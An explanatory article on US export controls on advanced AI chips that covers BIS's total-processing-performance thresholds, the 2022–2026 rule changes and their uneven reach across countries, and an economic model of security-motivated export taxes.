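# What Determines Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips, and Why They Fall Unevenly on Rivals

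## AI chips and the parts of an export control

An export control is a government rule that stops a seller from sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or makes the seller ask permission first. Governments have long applied such rules to weapons and to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the processors that train and run artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has rewritten these rules several times, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them.

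The rules treat buyers unevenly. A British university can order a rack of Nvidia's processors without a licence, but a Chinese company needs one, whether the rack is delivered to Shanghai or Frankfurt, and BIS reviews most such requests with a presumption of denial. Malaysian companies have also needed a licence since November 2026. Proposed explanations for this pattern include the buyer's military use of the chips, the seller's commercial interest, the technological gap between the two countries, the substitutes available to the buyer, the conduct of third countries, domestic politics and bargaining.

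### The chips and who makes them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train or run AI models. Nearly all the work in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, and an accelerator performs trillions of these operations a second by running thousands at once. Most of the relevant chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on a screen. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, sold the A100, then the H100 and H200, then newer generations such as Blackwell. It also made the H20, a weaker chip for China. AMD, also American, sells competing chips, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres.

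AI chips have military uses. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, gives the example of AI that models nuclear explosions, a task that needs fast chips to handle the volume of data.

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. Nvidia and AMD design their chips in the United States but own no chip factories, so TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates them by building the circuits on silicon wafers. TSMC needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns. Other essential tools come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix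 and Samsung, make most HBM, and Micron, a US company, makes the rest. TSMC or a specialist assembly company then joins the processor and memory in one package. China has its own chip designers, most notably Huawei, and its own leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, but SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet machines.

American companies design most advanced AI chips and make some of the tools used to manufacture them, but the chips are usually made in Taiwan. A control that applied only to goods shipped from the United States would therefore miss most of the trade.

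### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

A rule on "advanced" chips needs a number that separates them from ordinary ones. The American number is total processing performance (TPP). BIS defines it in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, its catalogue of controlled goods, and Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

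TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the largest number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can in theory perform each second. Bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count one multiply-and-add as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed printed on the data sheet in teraFLOPS (trillions of operations a second). For 16-bit numbers, TPP is the printed speed times 16. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

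Nvidia often advertises speeds for its newer chips that are twice what BIS counts. These chips can skip some multiplications by zero, a technique called sparsity, and BIS counts only the speed without it. In its H100 data sheet, NVIDIA (2024) notes that the starred speeds assume sparsity and are half as high otherwise, so halving them gives the speed BIS counts.

| Chip | Printed 16-bit speed (teraFLOPS) | Speed without sparsity | TPP |
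|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 (624 with sparsity) | 312 | 4,992 |
| H100 (SXM version) | 1,979 with sparsity | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| H200 (SXM version) | 1,979 with sparsity | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| H20 | 148 | 148 | 2,368 |

The speeds for the A100, H100 and H200 come from Nvidia, and those for the H20 from a trade press article, Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*.

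The main American threshold is a TPP of 4,800, which the A100 exceeds by 4 per cent. A second test catches smaller chips that a buyer could combine. It uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls under the strictest heading if its density is at least 5.92. A lower heading covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

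The H20 falls outside all of these. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) puts its density at 2.9, just under 3.2, compared with 19.4 for the H100. Such thin margins strongly suggest that Nvidia designed the chip to fit the rule.

In November 2026 BIS began to require a licence for chips going to any data centre that rents out more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese companies, among others. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, equates that with about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The formula supports this estimate, since 12 million divided by the H100's TPP of 15,832 is 758. The data sheet that rounds the H100's speed to 2,000 teraFLOPS gives a TPP of 16,000, and so exactly 750 chips.

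TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak for arithmetic and leaves out memory, but a chip running a finished model often spends its time waiting for data. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, yet it reads memory at 4.0 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the H100. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set new terms for sales to China that covered both measures, with TPP to be below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both ceilings, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second.

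### Six choices

An export control has six parts: the product threshold, the destination, the end user, the end use, the licence policy, and its application to goods made abroad.

The product threshold is the line just described, plus its exemptions. BIS exempts chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres unless their TPP reaches 4,800, so most gaming cards are exempt. HBM, a component of AI chips, also needs a licence when sold on its own to China and certain other places.

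BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups. The most important is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The group has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Licence requirements for AI chips extend beyond D:5 and cover about 40 countries in total, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees a higher risk that chips exported there will be sent on to other countries.

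A destination rule alone is easy to get round, since a Chinese company can open a data centre in a country with no restrictions. Export controls therefore also cover end users. BIS requires a licence to sell advanced chips anywhere outside the United States to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) reports that the agency has confirmed this. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a public register of foreign companies, institutions and people to whom exports need a licence, often for goods that others in the same country could buy without one.

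End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. Older ones cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons and, for certain countries, military use in general. The newer 12 million TPP rule is more ambitious because it applies even though the Chinese customer only rents time on the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of such a use, and according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS will presume knowledge where the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers. Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or posts for users, is exempt if the exporter files a report.

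Licence policy is BIS's stated rule for deciding licence applications. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its merits, and under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. A licence exception lets the exporter ship without applying, though it sometimes has to give notice or file reports.

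Licensing policy for the same chip can differ sharply depending on where it ships from and where it is going. Since January 2026, an H200 going from the United States to a customer in China has qualified for case-by-case review if the exporter meets conditions that include testing by an independent American laboratory and proof that American buyers will face no delay. An H200 re-exported to China from another country faces a presumption of denial, as does one bound for a Chinese company's data centre in a third country.

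The stated policy also affects which companies apply. BIS expected the January 2026 change to bring about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. A count of refused licences will therefore understate how strict a rule is, because it omits companies deterred from applying.

The United States also claims authority over some goods made abroad, through the foreign direct product rule. A foreign-made good falls under American export law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it was made in a factory whose essential equipment is itself the product of such technology. Since advanced chip factories depend on American tools and design software, the rule covers chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, even for a customer with no American connection. The Bureau of Industry and Security has widened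 the rule repeatedly, for instance in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024).

BIS also puts part of the burden of proof on chip factories. When a factory ships an advanced logic chip, the agency presumes that it is an AI chip for a data centre. The factory can rebut this with, for example, a specification from a BIS-approved designer or evidence that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The presumption is meant to stop front companies from ordering AI chips from foreign factories and describing them as something else.

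### Scope and stringency

The threshold, destination, end user, end use and foreign reach determine a control's scope, meaning which products, buyers, countries and uses it covers. Licence policy and any conditions BIS attaches to a licence determine the control's stringency, meaning how hard it is to export what the control covers. Stringency ranges from a reporting duty to a ban. In the five countries added in November 2026, for example, recipients with American headquarters face only monthly reporting, while everyone else needs a licence.

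The scope and stringency of export controls can move in different directions. In January 2026 the government lowered the stringency on H200 sales to China without changing the scope. In November it widened the scope to include rented computing power, with case-by-case review of applications. Washington's controls therefore did not simply tighten or loosen during 2026, and a theory that explains one change may not explain the other.

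### Taxes, quotas and bans

Economic models of export controls rarely contain licences. They contain an export tax, a quota or a ban, so it helps to see how the three relate. Suppose that sellers supply chips at \$25,000 each and foreign buyers take 50,000 of them. Suppose too that every \$1,000 added to the price puts buyers off 4,000 chips. (These figures are invented for the arithmetic.)

A tax of \$5,000 per chip raises the price to \$30,000 and cuts sales from 50,000 chips to 30,000, so the government collects \$150 million. A quota of 30,000 chips also raises the price to \$30,000, because buyers bid against each other for the smaller supply. Under the quota, however, the \$150 million goes to whoever holds the right to export, which is one reason companies care how a government hands out licences. Sales keep falling as the tax rises and reach zero at \$12,500. A ban therefore has the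 same effect on sales as a tax of \$12,500 or more, and it raises no money for anyone except smugglers.

A tax and a quota have different effects when demand changes. If foreign buyers want 10,000 more chips at every price, sales rise to 40,000 under the \$5,000 tax, while the quota keeps them at 30,000 and the price rises to \$32,500. A government that worries about how much computing power a rival accumulates therefore has reason to prefer the quota.

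The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and BIS's quantity limits look like quotas. A January 2025 rule, which BIS never enforced and has rescinded, capped many countries at 790 million TPP through 2027. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* quotes an estimate that this cap equals nearly 50,000 H100s, and dividing the cap by 15,832 TPP per H100 gives 49,900. Under the January 2026 terms for China, total exports of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the computing power that American customers have received in that same chip, so the quota rises as American customers receive more. A presumption of denial works much like a ban, and licence conditions such as laboratory testing work like a small tax that brings the government no revenue.

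The effect of any of these instruments depends on the import demand elasticity, which is the percentage fall in a buyer's purchases of an import divided by the percentage rise in its price. In the example, the \$5,000 tax raised the price by 20 per cent and cut purchases by 40 per cent, so the elasticity is 2.

Buyers with good substitutes have a high elasticity. If the same buyers had no substitutes, the 20 per cent price rise might cut purchases by only 10 per cent, to 45,000 chips, for an elasticity of 0.5. The tax would then raise \$225 million instead of \$150 million, and it would have to reach \$50,000 per chip, four times as much as before, to stop all sales. If harm is the gap between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay, a ban would also harm these buyers four times as much, by \$1.25 billion instead of \$312.5 million.

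## How the rules on AI chips have changed since 2022

US policy on AI chips for China began in 2022 as something close to a ban, and for some chips it has since moved closer to a quota. The list of products and countries under control has also grown. The table gives the main steps, where D:5 again means the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

| Date | Products | Destinations | Licence policy | Direction |
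|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | AI chips with a performance score of 4,800 or more and fast links to other chips; computers containing them; chipmaking equipment | China (Macau from January 2023) | Presumption of denial for most buyers | Tightened |
| 17 October 2023, in force 17 November | AI chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more; weaker chips with high performance density | 43 countries, plus companies anywhere with a parent in D:5 or Macau | Presumption of denial for D:5, Macau and their companies; presumption of approval for the rest | Tightened |
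| 2 December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory; more chipmaking equipment | D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial for most buyers | Tightened |
| 13 January 2025 (AI Diffusion Rule) | AI chips; the most advanced closed AI models | Worldwide | Exemptions for 18 partners, approval up to a cap for many countries, denial for the most sensitive | Tightened on paper; BIS never enforced it |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20 and chips with similar memory or link speeds | D:5, Macau and their companies | Licence needed, with no end date | Tightened |
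| July 2025 | H20 | China | Government promised to grant licences | Loosened |
| 15 January 2026 | Chips up to the H200's class | China and Macau, shipped from the United States | Case-by-case review in place of presumption of denial | Loosened |
| 31 May 2026 | AI chips above the main thresholds | Companies outside D:5 and Macau with a parent inside | BIS confirmed an existing licence requirement | Tightened in practice |
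| 16 November 2026, in force 19 November | AI chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to D:5 or Macau companies; AI chips for five more countries | Worldwide; Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Case-by-case review | Tightened |

### From October 2022 to November 2026

BIS gave exporters almost no warning of the first rule. It explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The agency took comments after issuing the rule and used them to revise it a year later.

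The October 2023 revision extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, leaving out some close partners that also appear on those lists. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) counts 43 countries. BIS had drawn up D:1 for national security concerns, D:4 for the spread of missile technology and D:5 for arms embargoes, but used them here because chips might pass through these countries to China. Press reports cited in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) predicted updates at least once a year, and updates followed at roughly that rate.

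BIS issued corrections in April 2024, as Akin's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* (2024) sets out. In October, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) allowed foreign data centres that passed a review to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The December 2024 rules extended controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the rules' aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. The rules took effect on 2 December, three days before their publication, though exporters had until the end of the month to comply for some items.

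In its last full week, the Biden administration published two more rules, the due diligence rule for chip factories and the AI Diffusion Rule. The Diffusion Rule required a licence for AI chips going anywhere in the world, with exemptions for close allies and caps for many other countries. Exporters did not have to meet most of its terms until 15 May 2025, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them.

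The government restricted the H20 without publishing a rule. In April 2025 it told Nvidia directly that the chip now needed a licence for China, and Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and the first ones followed in August, under an arrangement that would give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. The H20 still needed a licence, but the government now applied the requirement less strictly.

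A broader restriction took effect on 29 September 2025 and lasted six weeks. It automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, whereas BIS had previously restricted only the companies it named. After trade talks with China, BIS suspended this "Affiliates Rule" until 10 November 2026 (Swanson, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (PolicyRisk, 2026) lists a later Federal Register notice that extends the suspension.

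In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review, with a 25 per cent levy. The policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so a later chip does not qualify even if it is slower than the H200. Applicants must certify that making chips for China will not take factory capacity away from American buyers. They must also list any remote users who are located in, or whose parent companies are located in, China, Russia or certain other countries.

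The licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries dates from November 2023. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the stronger chips, into its own worldwide licence system. When BIS declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters had reason to doubt whether the older requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) relays a claim that Chinese companies had by then acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips through the gap, though this is not an official count.

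Reports of the November 2026 rule give different dates because BIS released it in stages. BIS announced the rule on 15 November, the text went on public inspection the next day, and the rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on 19 November. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), dated 18 November, correctly noted that the rule had not yet been published. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) both give 19 November as the date it became binding. The 60-day comment period does not delay it. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive, until 19 December. Data centres already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a licence, until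 17 February 2027.

### The 2023 redesign

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that scored at least 4,800 on a performance measure BIS then called "bits × TOPS" and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. A chip with a slower link could therefore still be sold to China, however powerful it was. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips, which must constantly pass results to each other.

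Nvidia made two such chips. The A800 was an A100 with a slower link, and the H800 was an H100 with a slower link.

| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence for China under the 2022 test | Licence for China under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |

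The slower links were a nuisance for buyers but not a serious obstacle. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS closed the gap in 2023 by dropping the link-speed test, so that a score of 4,800 was enough by itself. (In its replies to comments BIS wrote that it was keeping the test, but the revised entry contains only TPP and performance density, and Mondaq likewise describes density as the replacement for link speed.)

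BIS also replaced the old score with TPP because companies had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning. If a company counted each multiply-and-add as one operation instead of two, the A100 would score 2,496, well below the 4,800 threshold.

Dropping the link-speed test left designers another way to try to avoid the rule, by dividing a powerful chip into weaker ones. An H100, which has 814 square millimetres of silicon, could be split into four chips with a TPP of 3,958 each, all under 4,800, and a buyer could wire them back together. But the four chips would still far exceed the performance density limit of 5.92. Each would have a quarter of the TPP on a quarter of the silicon, so its density would be 19.4, the same as the full chip's.

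To avoid the lower heading as well, a chip with a TPP of 3,958 would need a density below 1.6. Its circuits would have to be spread over more than 2,470 square millimetres, about three times the silicon in an H100. The seller can comply only by wasting silicon, which is expensive. The H20, for example, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, which implies an area of about 816 square millimetres. Nvidia therefore used roughly as much silicon as in an H100 to sell 15 per cent of the computing power.

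The density test doesn't apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. Ten chips with a TPP of 1,599 would together match an H100's TPP and need no licence, though linking so many small chips takes extra power and time.

The redesigned test still did not count memory speed, the H20's strong point, but the government's April 2025 demand covered both memory and link speeds. Each version of the test left out some feature that matters to buyers, Nvidia built a chip for China that was good at that feature, and the government later added it. A theory of these controls therefore has to account for how the seller responds to the rules, since the government is partly reacting to chips that its own earlier rule led Nvidia to build.

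### What needs explaining

BIS bases its main limits on a chip's capabilities, although its stated concern is how the Chinese military will use the chip. The agency says China's policy of merging civilian and military technology makes it very hard to tell which sales are purely civilian. As a result, the same limits apply to military and civilian buyers, from weapons laboratories to online shops.

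BIS treats countries differently even when it does not accuse them of anything. Under the 2023 rule, a Saudi buyer of an H100 needed a licence that BIS presumed it would grant, which put the buyer between a British one and a Chinese one. Saudi Arabia was in this middle group because of an old list about missiles. Malaysia was on none of the lists, and it became one of the largest importers of advanced chips, along with Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS added all four to the countries that need licences in November 2026 because it feared onward shipment. It does not seem to have acted because of their own military ambitions.

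BIS has steadily widened the range of products it controls. It began with chips and the computers built around them, then in 2023 added labels to nine other catalogue entries to cover any product, such as a network server, that performs as well as a controlled chip. It added memory in 2024 and rented computing power in 2026. The Diffusion Rule also covered the weights of closed AI models (the numbers a model learns in training, which the developer keeps private) if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. The control on weights is the only one of these extensions that BIS has fully withdrawn.

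Washington has loosened controls on direct sales to China while tightening the other routes by which Chinese companies obtain computing power, and this is the hardest pattern to explain. Chinese buyers gained access to the H20 in 2025, and in January 2026 chip companies won the right to apply to sell them the H200. In May and November 2026, BIS tightened controls on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, on data centres that rent to Chinese companies, and on five countries through which chips might reach them. Growing hostility towards China should have led to tighter controls on direct sales too. Pressure from chip companies might explain the looser controls, but it does not easily explain why those companies then lost the freedom to sell to Kuala Lumpur without a licence.

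The government's stated goal has also shifted. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected the older "sliding scale" approach of staying only a couple of generations ahead of China and called for "as large a lead as possible". The January 2026 terms resemble the older approach. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the conditions are meant to stop the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding American ones, which is a much weaker aim than Sullivan's.

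### Why no single index captures stringency

To test any theory of these changes, we need to score them. The obvious method is a scale: 0 for no licence requirement, 1 for a reporting duty, 2 for a presumption of approval, 3 for case-by-case review and 4 for a presumption of denial. This works for one chip on one route, but averaging scores across routes causes problems, as in the case of the H200.

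| Route for an H200 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From the United States to a company in China | 4 | 3 |
| To a Malaysian company for its own use | 0 | 3 |
| To a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia | 4 | 4 |
| To a Malaysian data centre that rents a fifth of its capacity, more than 12 million TPP, to Chinese companies | 0 | 3 |
| Simple average | 2.0 | 3.25 |

The simple average rises by more than half, so policy looks much tighter. But if direct sales to China get 80 per cent of the weight and the other three routes share the rest, the index falls from 3.47 to 3.07, and policy looks looser. The index falls whenever direct sales get more than two-thirds of the weight. Trade figures cannot be used to set the weights, because a ban that works reduces trade to nothing, so the strictest controls would count for least.

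The ladder also spaces its rungs equally, which is doubtful. Moving from a presumption of approval to case-by-case review may change few decisions, while moving from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial may end nearly all sales. A tax equivalent, the export tax that would reduce sales by the same amount as the rule, avoids arbitrary rungs, but it depends on the buyer as much as on the rule. In the earlier invented example, the same ban equalled a tax of \$12,500 on buyers with good substitutes and \$50,000 on buyers without them.

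Another problem is that published rules differ from enforced ones. An index built from the Federal Register would peak in January 2025 with the Diffusion Rule and stay high until the rule was repealed in November 2026, although BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. It would also miss the H20 restriction, which the government never published as a rule, and the May 2026 statement, which changed no regulation but probably changed what exporters did.

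Sometimes even the published rule has no agreed score. When BIS issued the November 2026 rule, it asserted that its 2023 control had always covered data centres where a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of the computing power, according to Holland & Knight. But WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A Malaysian data centre that rented most of its H200s to a Chinese company in December 2025 therefore scores either 0 or 4, depending on whether one accepts BIS's reading of its own rule.

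Licence decisions would be a better guide to how the controls work in practice, but outsiders see few of them. The law requires BIS to keep much of its licensing information confidential unless it finds that release is in the national interest. Companies commenting on the 2022 rule asked that any published figures include pending applications, applications returned without a decision and licences granted with heavy conditions, because an approval rate alone would not show them.

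The controls can also become stricter without any new rule. Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, only just exceeds the TPP threshold of 4,800, while its H100, from 2022, has a TPP 3.3 times as high as the threshold. As chips improve, the same threshold restricts a larger share of the chips on the market, and a Chinese company that could buy only chips that don't need a license would fall further behind every year.

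An adequate measure of the controls therefore has to be a grid, with a cell for each combination of chip, buyer and route, and separate entries for the published rule and the rule as enforced. This makes statistical testing hard, because the American rules have changed only a handful of times, and most changes affected several cells at once, sometimes in opposite directions.

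## The security motive: foreign military use and the optimal control

The American government justifies its chip controls on national security grounds. When BIS announced the first rule in October 2022, it said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to produce military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to make military decisions and logistics faster and more accurate, to improve autonomous weapons, and to commit human rights abuses. Most of this matches the usual purpose of American export controls, which CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes as keeping dual-use technology away from strategic competitors. But almost anything a country imports helps its army a little, so a government that fears a rival still has to decide which goods to restrict and how strictly.

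### Trade that frees resources for arms

Private companies have little reason to consider how a sale affects their own country's security. If Nvidia sells a chip that ends up in a Chinese weapons laboratory, Nvidia keeps the profit and all Americans bear the added danger. Economists call this effect a security externality, by analogy with pollution, where a factory and its customers ignore the harm to the factory's neighbours. Without government controls, companies will sell more to a rival country than is good for their own.

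*Power Politics and International Trade* (Gowa and Mansfield 1993) applied this idea to trade in general. Other scholars had explained trade barriers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains from taxing imports whatever the other does, so both do and end up poorer. Gowa and Mansfield argued that this explanation omits the most critical aspect of free trade agreements, their effect on security. Trade lets a country produce more with the same workers and machines, and its government can spend the gain on arms.

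Suppose a country needs 100,000 workers to make its own machine tools, but only 60,000 to make the exports that would pay for the same tools from abroad. Trade frees 40,000 workers, who can build warships instead. The imports do not need to have a military use, since importing toys on the same terms would free just as many workers.

If this is right, countries should trade more freely with allies than with rivals, because an ally's extra arms make them safer too. Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether military alliances raise trade. The pattern is clearer for dual-use goods. Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, find that in 1990 countries in the same Cold War bloc traded dual-use goods as if that trade were subsidised by 40 per cent, relative to other goods and other pairs of countries. This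 advantage had vanished by 2019, but the war in Ukraine has reversed about half of the decline since 1995 among today's blocs.

Gowa and Mansfield's argument gives a government a reason to trade less with a rival, but no reason to restrict chips rather than soybeans, since trade in either frees resources that the rival can use for its military. Alekseev and Lin, two economists at Harvard Business School, built a model that distinguishes between goods.

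### A model with two countries and two armies

In the simplest version, each of the two countries has a company that makes one good using only labour. A household and a defence department in each country buy both the home and the foreign good, and the household pays for the defence department through a lump-sum tax. Both countries also make another good that they trade freely, which keeps wages fixed, so trade taxes change only the prices of the taxed goods.

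Each government wants to maximise national welfare, which adds a military contest to the household's well-being:

$$W_i = B_i + \frac{\eta_i}{\eta_i-1}\,c_i^{\frac{\eta_i-1}{\eta_i}} + \beta_i\,\frac{\zeta_i}{\zeta_i-1}\left(\frac{m_i}{m_{-i}}\right)^{\frac{\zeta_i-1}{\zeta_i}}$$

Here *i* is the home country and *−i* the foreign one, *B* is the household's consumption of the freely traded good, and *c* is its other consumption. *m* is the army's equipment, and the last term depends on the ratio of home to foreign equipment. *β* is the weight on national security, while *η* and *ζ* set how quickly extra consumption and extra military advantage lose their value. Both governments choose their trade taxes and defence budgets at the same time.

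If *β* is zero, a government taxes exports only to get a better price for them, as a monopolist would. Once security matters, it also taxes exports to raise the foreign army's costs. Each dollar of extra foreign military cost is worth *M_i / M_−i* dollars at home, where *M* is military spending. If a tax makes everything the foreign army buys 1 per cent more expensive and its budget does not change, it gets 1 per cent less equipment. This improves the ratio of home to foreign equipment as much as a 1 per cent increase in home equipment would. A government that has chosen its defence budget well values that improvement at 1 per cent of its budget, while the tax costs the foreign army 1 per cent of its own. If the United States spends three times as much as China on its military, it therefore gains three dollars' worth of security for every dollar it adds to the Chinese army's costs.

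Oddly, if China doubled its military budget and the United States left its own unchanged, the weight would halve, because an extra dollar of cost would set back a richer army less. In this model, growing fear of a rival raises the tax through *β*, which makes the home government spend more on defence, but a bigger foreign army doesn't raise the tax by itself.

Most chips reach an army inside other products, so Alekseev and Lin extend the model to companies that buy from each other. They replace the share of sales made directly to the foreign army with military centrality, which also includes indirect sales. Suppose that out of each dollar of chip sales to China, 4 cents come from the army and 32 cents from a server maker that sells half its servers to the army. The direct military share is 4 percent, but military centrality is 20 percent because it includes half of the server maker's 32 cents.

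Chips also come back. If a Chinese factory puts American chips into laptops and sells them to Americans, an American export tax makes those laptops dearer. Distortion centrality measures this, as the share of foreign chip sales that returns to the home country inside imports, with an adjustment for the taxes along the way. The optimal export tax on good *k* is then:

$$\frac{\tau^{X}_{-i,k}-1}{\tau^{X}_{-i,k}} = -\,\frac{\mathcal{T}^{X}_{-i,k}+\tau^{M}_{-i,k}\left[\left(\frac{M_i}{M_{-i}}\right)\mathcal{C}^{M}_{-i,k}-\mathcal{C}^{D}_{i,k}\right]}{\mathcal{E}^{-i,k}_{-i,k}-1}$$

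| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\tau^{X}_{-i,k}$ | One plus the home country's export tax rate on good *k*, so the left side is the tax as a share of the price including that tax |
| $\mathcal{T}^{X}_{-i,k}$ | The terms-of-trade part, which a seller with market power would charge even a friendly country |
| $\tau^{M}_{-i,k}$ | One plus the foreign country's import tariff on the good |
| $M_i / M_{-i}$ | Home military spending divided by foreign military spending, which is the security weight |
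| $\mathcal{C}^{M}_{-i,k}$ | Military centrality of the good in the foreign country |
| $\mathcal{C}^{D}_{i,k}$ | Distortion centrality of the good in the home country |
| $\mathcal{E}^{-i,k}_{-i,k}$ | Percentage change in foreign spending on the good, tax included, when the tax raises its price by 1 per cent |

The minus sign looks strange but does no harm. If a 1 per cent price rise cuts purchases by 2 per cent, spending falls by 1 per cent, so the bottom of the fraction is −1 − 1, or −2. Apart from its sign, this is the ordinary import demand elasticity of 2. Without the terms-of-trade part and the foreign tariff, the formula becomes:

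Security tax (as a share of the price) = (security weight × military centrality − distortion centrality) ÷ elasticity

The elasticity is in the denominator because the government loses tax revenue on every chip that the tax stops foreigners from buying. When buyers can easily switch to another supplier, the government gives up a lot of revenue for each unit of pressure it puts on the foreign military.

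### What the formula implies for chips

Alekseev and Lin illustrate the formula with American chips sold to China. They suppose that about 20 cents of each dollar of sales go to the Chinese military and about 10 cents return to the United States in electronics. The table applies the formula to these figures for a chip that costs \$25,000 before tax. The weight of 3 is close to the ratio of American to Chinese military spending in their calibration, about 2.9. The elasticities of 2 and 5 are invented.

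| Security weight | Elasticity | Calculation | Tax on the pre-tax price | Tax on a \$25,000 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.05 | 5.3% | \$1,316 |
| 1 | 5 | (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ 5 = 0.02 | 2.0% | \$510 |
| 3 | 2 | (0.60 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.25 | 33.3% | \$8,333 |
| 3 | 5 | (0.60 − 0.10) ÷ 5 = 0.10 | 11.1% | \$2,778 |

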